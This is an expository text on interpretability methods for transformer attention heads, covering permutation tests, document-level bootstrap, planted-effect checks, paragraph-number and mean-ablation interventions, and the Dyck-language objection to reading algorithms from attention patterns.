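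The four labelled residuals sum to 0.10, so their mean is +0.025. There are six ways to place two labels in each of the two groups, which gives 36 arrangements. Only two sum to at least 0.10, the real one (0.08 + 0.02) and one other (0.08 + 0.03), so the p-value is 2/36, or 0.056. Shuffling the labels freely among all eight pairs would allow 70 arrangements, and again only two would reach 0.10, for a p-value of 0.029. This looks more convincing only because the extra arrangements put three or four labels at the same distance, unlike the real data.

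Real data have too many arrangements to list, so researchers usually draw a random sample of, say, 999 shuffles. To get the p-value, they count the shuffles that match or exceed the real result, add one, and divide the total by 1,000. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the 5% level would produce about seven false positives. To guard against this, researchers can record the largest result from any head in each shuffle and compare the real results with those maxima.

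Shuffling individual pairs still overstates the certainty, because labels usually belong to tokens. For example, one phrase ending creates a labelled pair with every later phrase ending. Swapping whole sets of labels between texts of the same length is safer, for example by applying the phrase endings of one string to the attention weights of another. This preserves the spacing of the labels and exposes heads that attend to fixed positions, because their residuals would be just as high with the wrong text's labels. These shuffles can't rule out a simple preference for certain tokens unless they move labels only between pairs with the same key token.

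### Resampling whole documents

Resampling estimates how much a result would vary with a different collection of texts. The researcher draws documents at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original collection, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher must recalculate both the distance averages and the mean residual for each new collection. After a few thousand collections, the middle 95% of the mean residuals gives a 95% confidence interval. If the program has stored each document's sums and counts, the researcher can do this without running the model again.

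Drawing individual pairs would make the interval too narrow. If each document supplies m pairs whose residuals have a correlation of r with each other, the variance of the mean is

1 + (m − 1)r

times what it would be for independent pairs. With ten documents, 1,000 pairs in each and a correlation of only 0.01, this factor is 11. The 10,000 pairs are then worth about 910 independent ones, and the standard error is 3.3 times as large as a naive calculation gives.

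For the study of paragraph boundaries, Xiang resampled the documents 2,000 times. To compare two models, Xiang used the same resampled documents for both, so that differences between documents largely cancelled. Resampling documents doesn't measure variation between training runs. That requires several trained models, and Xiang had three per condition. The chance that all three agree on the direction of an effect by luck is one in eight, so Xiang treats such agreement as only suggestive.

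### Planted effects and untrained models

Researchers can test whether the analysis would find an effect of known size by planting one. They pick random token pairs as fake labels and add a constant δ to those pairs' attention scores. They do this by multiplying the pairs' attention weights by exp δ, then dividing each query's weights by their new total.

Suppose the average weight at some distance is 0.02, and the planted effect multiplies the weights of the labelled pairs, 30% of the pairs at that distance, by 1.5. Ignoring the small change in the totals, the labelled pairs now average 0.03 and all pairs at that distance average 0.023. The labelled pairs should therefore have a mean residual of +0.007, which is the planted increase of 0.010 multiplied by 1 − f, where f = 0.3 is the labelled fraction. A different result would point to a mistake in the analysis. Repeating the test with weaker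 effects shows how small an effect the data can reveal.

Another useful check is to run the analysis with the real labels on an artificial head that doesn't respond to content. A head that spreads its attention evenly is the simplest choice, and one with the real head's distance curve is a stricter test. Any mean residual on the labelled pairs must then come from their positions.

Researchers can use an untrained model, with random parameters, to test whether a pattern comes from the architecture or the labels rather than from learning. Adler and colleagues found that even random parameters make a head favour some tokens slightly. But an untrained head has little preference for nearby tokens, so finding no pattern in an untrained model doesn't rule out leftover positional bias in the trained one. Better controls are trained models that cannot have learned the property in question, such as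 the position-only grammar models or models trained on meaningless labels.

### What random paragraph labels showed

Xiang could use meaningless labels because the models in the study receive a paragraph number with every token. The control models were identical except that their paragraph numbers came from random boundaries. These were as frequent as the real ones and changed at every training step, so the control models had no stable boundaries to learn.

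The control models showed the effect too. The table gives its size on the logarithmic scale, estimated at exactly matched distances. The percentages are the typical weight between paragraphs relative to the typical weight within a paragraph.

| Texts | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | −0.772 (46%) | −0.238 (79%) | −0.534 |
| WikiText-2 | −0.481 (62%) | −0.220 (80%) | −0.261 |
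| OpenWebText | −0.305 (74%) | −0.326 (72%) | +0.021 |

Random labels reproduced about a third of the effect for Python, almost half for WikiText-2 and all of it for OpenWebText. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for Python and for WikiText-2 (−0.341 to −0.171), but not for OpenWebText (−0.059 to +0.093).

Xiang attributes the control models' result to a generic reaction to the extra coordinate. A likely mechanism is that a difference in paragraph number rotates the query and key relative to each other, which lowers their score if they would otherwise point in similar directions. This would happen even if the boundary meant nothing.

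The OpenWebText result also shows why a narrow confidence interval isn't enough. The interval for the effect with real labels was −0.367 to −0.249, well away from zero, so neither chance nor token distance explains the effect. But the effect isn't evidence that the models respond more to real paragraphs than to arbitrary ones.

### Changing only the paragraph number

Xiang next changed the paragraph numbers given to trained models but kept the tokens the same. In "This is what I love. You are the reason.", giving the second sentence its own paragraph number lowered the log weight from "You" back to the first sentence by 3.1, which cut the weight to less than a twentieth of its previous value. This change has no effect on models without a paragraph coordinate.

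For whole collections of text, Xiang used a scale where 0 is the average for pairs within a paragraph and 1 is the average for pairs across a real boundary. Adding a false boundary between two sentences of a paragraph moved the affected pairs from about 0.2 to 1.06 in WikiText-2 and 1.07 in OpenWebText, and from −1.85 to 1.52 in Python. Giving two real paragraphs the same number moved pairs from 1 to −0.30 in both prose collections and to −2.77 in Python. The tokens never changed, so neither vocabulary nor topic can explain these shifts.

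The direction of the shifts is less clear. Xiang describes merging paragraphs as lowering attention and splitting them as raising it, which is the opposite of both the example sentence and the main estimates. The description may have the sign reversed, or pairs across boundaries may have the higher reference level, because the two levels are not matched on distance and subtracting a straight line leaves the remainder too high at long distances. Either way, the experiment shows that paragraph numbers change attention, but it is weak evidence that boundaries reduce it.

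A further experiment tested whether the paragraph numbers matter for prediction. The table shows the average loss on new text, where lower is better. The last row shows the loss for separate models that Xiang trained with ordinary rotary encoding and no paragraph numbers.

| Paragraph numbers | Python | WikiText-2 | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.383 | 5.411 | 5.622 |
| Changing at regular intervals | 2.480 | 5.479 | 5.683 |
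| Random | 2.641 | 5.562 | 5.720 |
| The same for every token | 2.720 | 5.758 | 5.922 |
| None (separate models) | 2.385 | 5.383 | 5.593 |

The order of the first four rows was the same in every training run. Paragraph numbers enter these models only through the rotation of queries and keys, so the extra loss must come from changes in attention. Even in OpenWebText, where the attention effect was no larger with real labels than with random ones, the models predicted better with real numbers. But the models trained without paragraph numbers predicted just as well or slightly better. A trained model can therefore depend on a signal that gives it no overall advantage, and part of the extra loss may come from input unlike anything the model saw in training.

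Xiang also tested whether a few tokens were responsible for the boundary effect, by blocking attention between paragraphs to the 5% of tokens that contributed most. In WikiText-2, the effect shrank from −0.481 to −0.001, while blocking the same number of random tokens left it at −0.468. But the chosen tokens were mostly common words that took part in many more pairs than the random ones. When Xiang blocked enough random tokens to remove the same number of pairs, the effect shrank to −0.090. Most of the change therefore came from how much attention was missing rather than which tokens had received it.

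### Replacing attention with fixed averages

Most models have no paragraph number to change. A more general test is to replace a head's attention weights with fixed averages and measure how much worse the model performs. The head still passes on the current text's value vectors, but it combines them in the same proportions for every text. Adler and colleagues' mean-field replacement is similar but averages by token identity instead of position.

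Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, applied this test to BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They replaced each head's attention matrix with its entry-by-entry average over a collection of texts, then trained a small classifier on the frozen model for each of six tasks. Replacing the matrices in every head reduced performance by 8% on average, and replacing them in half the heads made little difference. The stronger models lost more performance. These are some of the scores for the smaller version of RoBERTa.

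| Attention weights | Grammatical acceptability | Sentiment | Inference | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Each head's average | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| A generic decline with distance | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Zero | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

On three of these tasks, the generic distance curve was about as bad as removing attention. The curve was a fixed formula rather than an average of each head's own weights, so a distance average might not do as badly. The averages that Hassid and colleagues used also include attention to the special tokens at the start and end of the input, which a function of distance can't represent.

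The loss on these tasks was small partly because the test was lenient. The classifiers were trained after the replacement, so they could adapt to it, and many classification tasks need little information about word order. On the models' original task of filling in missing words, the logarithm of the perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5 from about 2, which is worse. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models' specialisation in that task, not to a greater need for attention.

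In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-sized models with 144 heads, chose the quarter of the heads whose attention weights varied least between texts, and fixed those weights at their averages. When they did this between 25% and 60% of the way through training, the final perplexity was only about 0.7% higher than normal. When they did it after training, perplexity rose by 8.2%. This suggests that a model can learn to do without content-dependent attention in those heads if it continues training, but that a finished model relies on it. A test of whether a residual pattern matters to a particular model should therefore replace the weights after training, with no further adjustment to the model.

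How much performance drops also depends on which heads are fixed. Fixing half of the heads midway through training raised perplexity by 2.5% when the least variable heads were chosen and by 3.6% when heads were chosen at random from the same layers. Removing the least variable heads entirely raised it by 3.0%, so their fixed weights still helped. In Qwen3-4B, a much larger model, fixing 10% of the heads without retraining lowered average accuracy on five tasks by 0.37 percentage points.

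Li and colleagues measured variability with what is essentially a mean squared residual, measured from the average at each pair of positions rather than at each distance. They found that replacing heads with larger values tended to do more immediate damage. The rank correlation was 0.54 after adjusting for the layer and for how widely each head spread its attention. Large residuals are a moderately good sign that a model depends on a head's response to content, but many heads will be exceptions.

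Li and colleagues also compressed the averages into a formula with one term a for the key's position and one term r for distance:

fixed weight = exp[a(i) + r(p)] / Z(j)

where Z(j) makes the weights of each query sum to 1. Using this formula instead of the full averages changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014%. For heads with low variability, position therefore seems to act through a preference for certain places in the text and a preference for certain distances, which add up in the scores. The formula includes attention sinks and the effect of context length, so it would also make a better artificial head for the positional check above than a plain distance curve.

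#### Testing a particular pattern

Replacing a head's attention weights with averages removes everything the head does in response to content. If the model then performs worse, some of this matters, but not necessarily the pattern under study. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) suggest a more specific test in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They had a language model write short programs that predict a head's attention from the text alone, then replaced the real weights with the programs' output. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced.

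In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, setting the heads' output to zero did more harm than using the matching programs in their place. In TinyLlama-1.1B, the two were equally harmful until about a quarter of the heads had been changed. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the heads that were easiest to imitate are mostly attention sinks, which can be removed with little effect on the model. Reproducing a head's attention accurately is therefore weak evidence that the pattern matters to the model, unless removing the head does damage.

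The same idea could test a residual pattern such as extra attention to phrase endings. The test first replaces the head's weights with distance averages, rescaled to sum to 1 for each query. It then multiplies the weights of the labelled pairs by the ratio observed at each distance and rescales again. For example, if the loss is 3.00 with the original weights, 3.20 with the averages alone and 3.05 with the pattern added, the pattern removes 75% of the increase in loss caused by the averages. If adding the same pattern with shuffled labels gives 3.19, the improvement depends on the labels being right.

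Several details can distort the results:

- The source of the averages matters. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used averages from the test prompts in one experiment and from separate prompts without repetition in another, and points out that these answer different questions. Averages from prompts with the same structure may preserve part of the behaviour that the replacement was meant to remove.
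- A head chosen because replacing it had a large effect will usually show a smaller effect on new texts, since luck contributed to its selection. Choosing heads on one set of texts and measuring the effect on another avoids this.
- Sinks can rank highly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked heads by the effect of changing their attention between two stages of training. Many of the top heads had simply learned to attend to the first token, and the study excluded heads in which every query's weight on that token had increased.
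- Some interventions remove more than the response to content. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) set the query and key matrices of selected heads to zero, or back to their values after one training step. Both changes also destroy what the head has learned about distance, so the damage could come from either.
- Other heads may do the same job. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, explain that removing either of two redundant heads may have little effect even if removing both would be very harmful. A small loss from one head therefore doesn't show that its pattern is useless.

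### Adding attention to function words

An intervention can also strengthen a pattern instead of removing it. Dangal and Shakya tested whether function words (articles, prepositions and, by their definition, punctuation) relay information across a sentence. They added a constant of up to 2 to the attention score of every function word, in all heads and layers, and reported that attention to these words rose by 16% to 24%.

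Prediction hardly improved. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant gain at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by 1.6 percentage points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse at 40 to 90, for a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, though that result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does and does not determine how well it predicts.

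It is unclear how much attention the intervention moved. Adding 2 to a score multiplies the odds by 7.4, so within a single head, the weight on function words would rise by only 16% to 24% if they already had about 80% of the attention. The starting value for OPT-1.3B, 0.0113, is the same as that model's average over all tokens at distance 5. The reported rise may therefore describe all tokens at that distance, and the change for function words was probably much larger if so. Dangal and Shakya checked the rise only at distance 5, although most of the predictions they tested involved longer distances.

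A model may need the attention it normally gives to function words without benefiting from more, especially if every head has to provide the extra. Even a perfectly measured increase would therefore not settle whether the pattern matters to the model. Reducing that attention to the average for its token distance would directly test whether the model needs it.

Dangal and Shakya did find that function words can help. Inserting commas near clause boundaries in GPT-2's input lowered the probability of a target word 80 tokens later by 0.007, while inserting random content words lowered it by 0.029. They suggest that a comma is useful because of the information its hidden state collects, not because later tokens attend to it strongly. The results fit this explanation, but the content words were inserted at random positions, so the placement of the commas may explain part of the difference.

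Their comparison between models is less persuasive. They tested whether a model could pick the right name from four, and at a distance of 80 tokens OPT-1.3B succeeded 84% of the time, against 58.5% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. Attention falls more steeply with distance in LLaMA-3.2-1B, so its lower score is what one would expect if the decline mattered, but they present the result as the opposite. Their view is better supported by the fact that both models improved as the distance grew, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

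### The objection from bracket languages

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) raise a more fundamental objection in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. They studied Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types. To predict which closing bracket can come next, a model needs to know the type of the last bracket still open. The obvious solution is to attend to that bracket, and earlier work had found heads that seemed to do so.

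But a model can also solve the task by making completed pairs cancel out. If an opening bracket and its partner contribute equal and opposite vectors, attending to both has no effect on the prediction. Wen and colleagues proved that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, perfect prediction at every length requires this kind of cancellation. In terms of attention scores, the difference

s(j, opening bracket) − s(j, its closing partner)

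must be the same for every query j that is a closing bracket. Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including one that gives every token the same weight. Wen and colleagues trained models with uniform attention and they reached over 99% accuracy. The position-only grammar models make a similar point for a more complicated language.

Ordinary training also produced very different patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points, and all reached at least 97% accuracy. They measured the difference between two models as the sum of squared differences between their attention weights on the same string. The average difference was 2.20 with positional encoding and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random attention matrices. Most of the patterns did not pick out the last open bracket.

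This undermines any inference from a residual pattern to the algorithm a task requires. Even if one model attends to phrase endings, another with the same accuracy may not. It is therefore also important to repeat the training, which Allen-Zhu and Li did not do. How much this problem affects larger models is harder to judge. When Wen and colleagues gave the models less freedom by fixing the first layer's output, the patterns varied much less, with the average difference falling to 0.24. They also compared raw attention weights, and two models with different positional preferences could still have similar residuals.

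Despite this objection, researchers can still find out what a pattern does in a particular model. Wen and colleagues say that their results do not rule out interpretable patterns or contradict research that traces how a specific trained model works. Kadem and Zheng likewise regard attention patterns as a source of hypotheses that interventions have to test.

Residual patterns help in choosing which interventions to try, because there are too many to try them all. The heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and testing pairs is often necessary because heads can be redundant. Residuals can narrow these to a short list and help predict which tokens should matter. The list may still leave out important heads, as happened when Adler and colleagues chose heads by their deviations. Also testing some heads with no visible pattern would show whether the heads chosen from residuals matter more than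 the rest.
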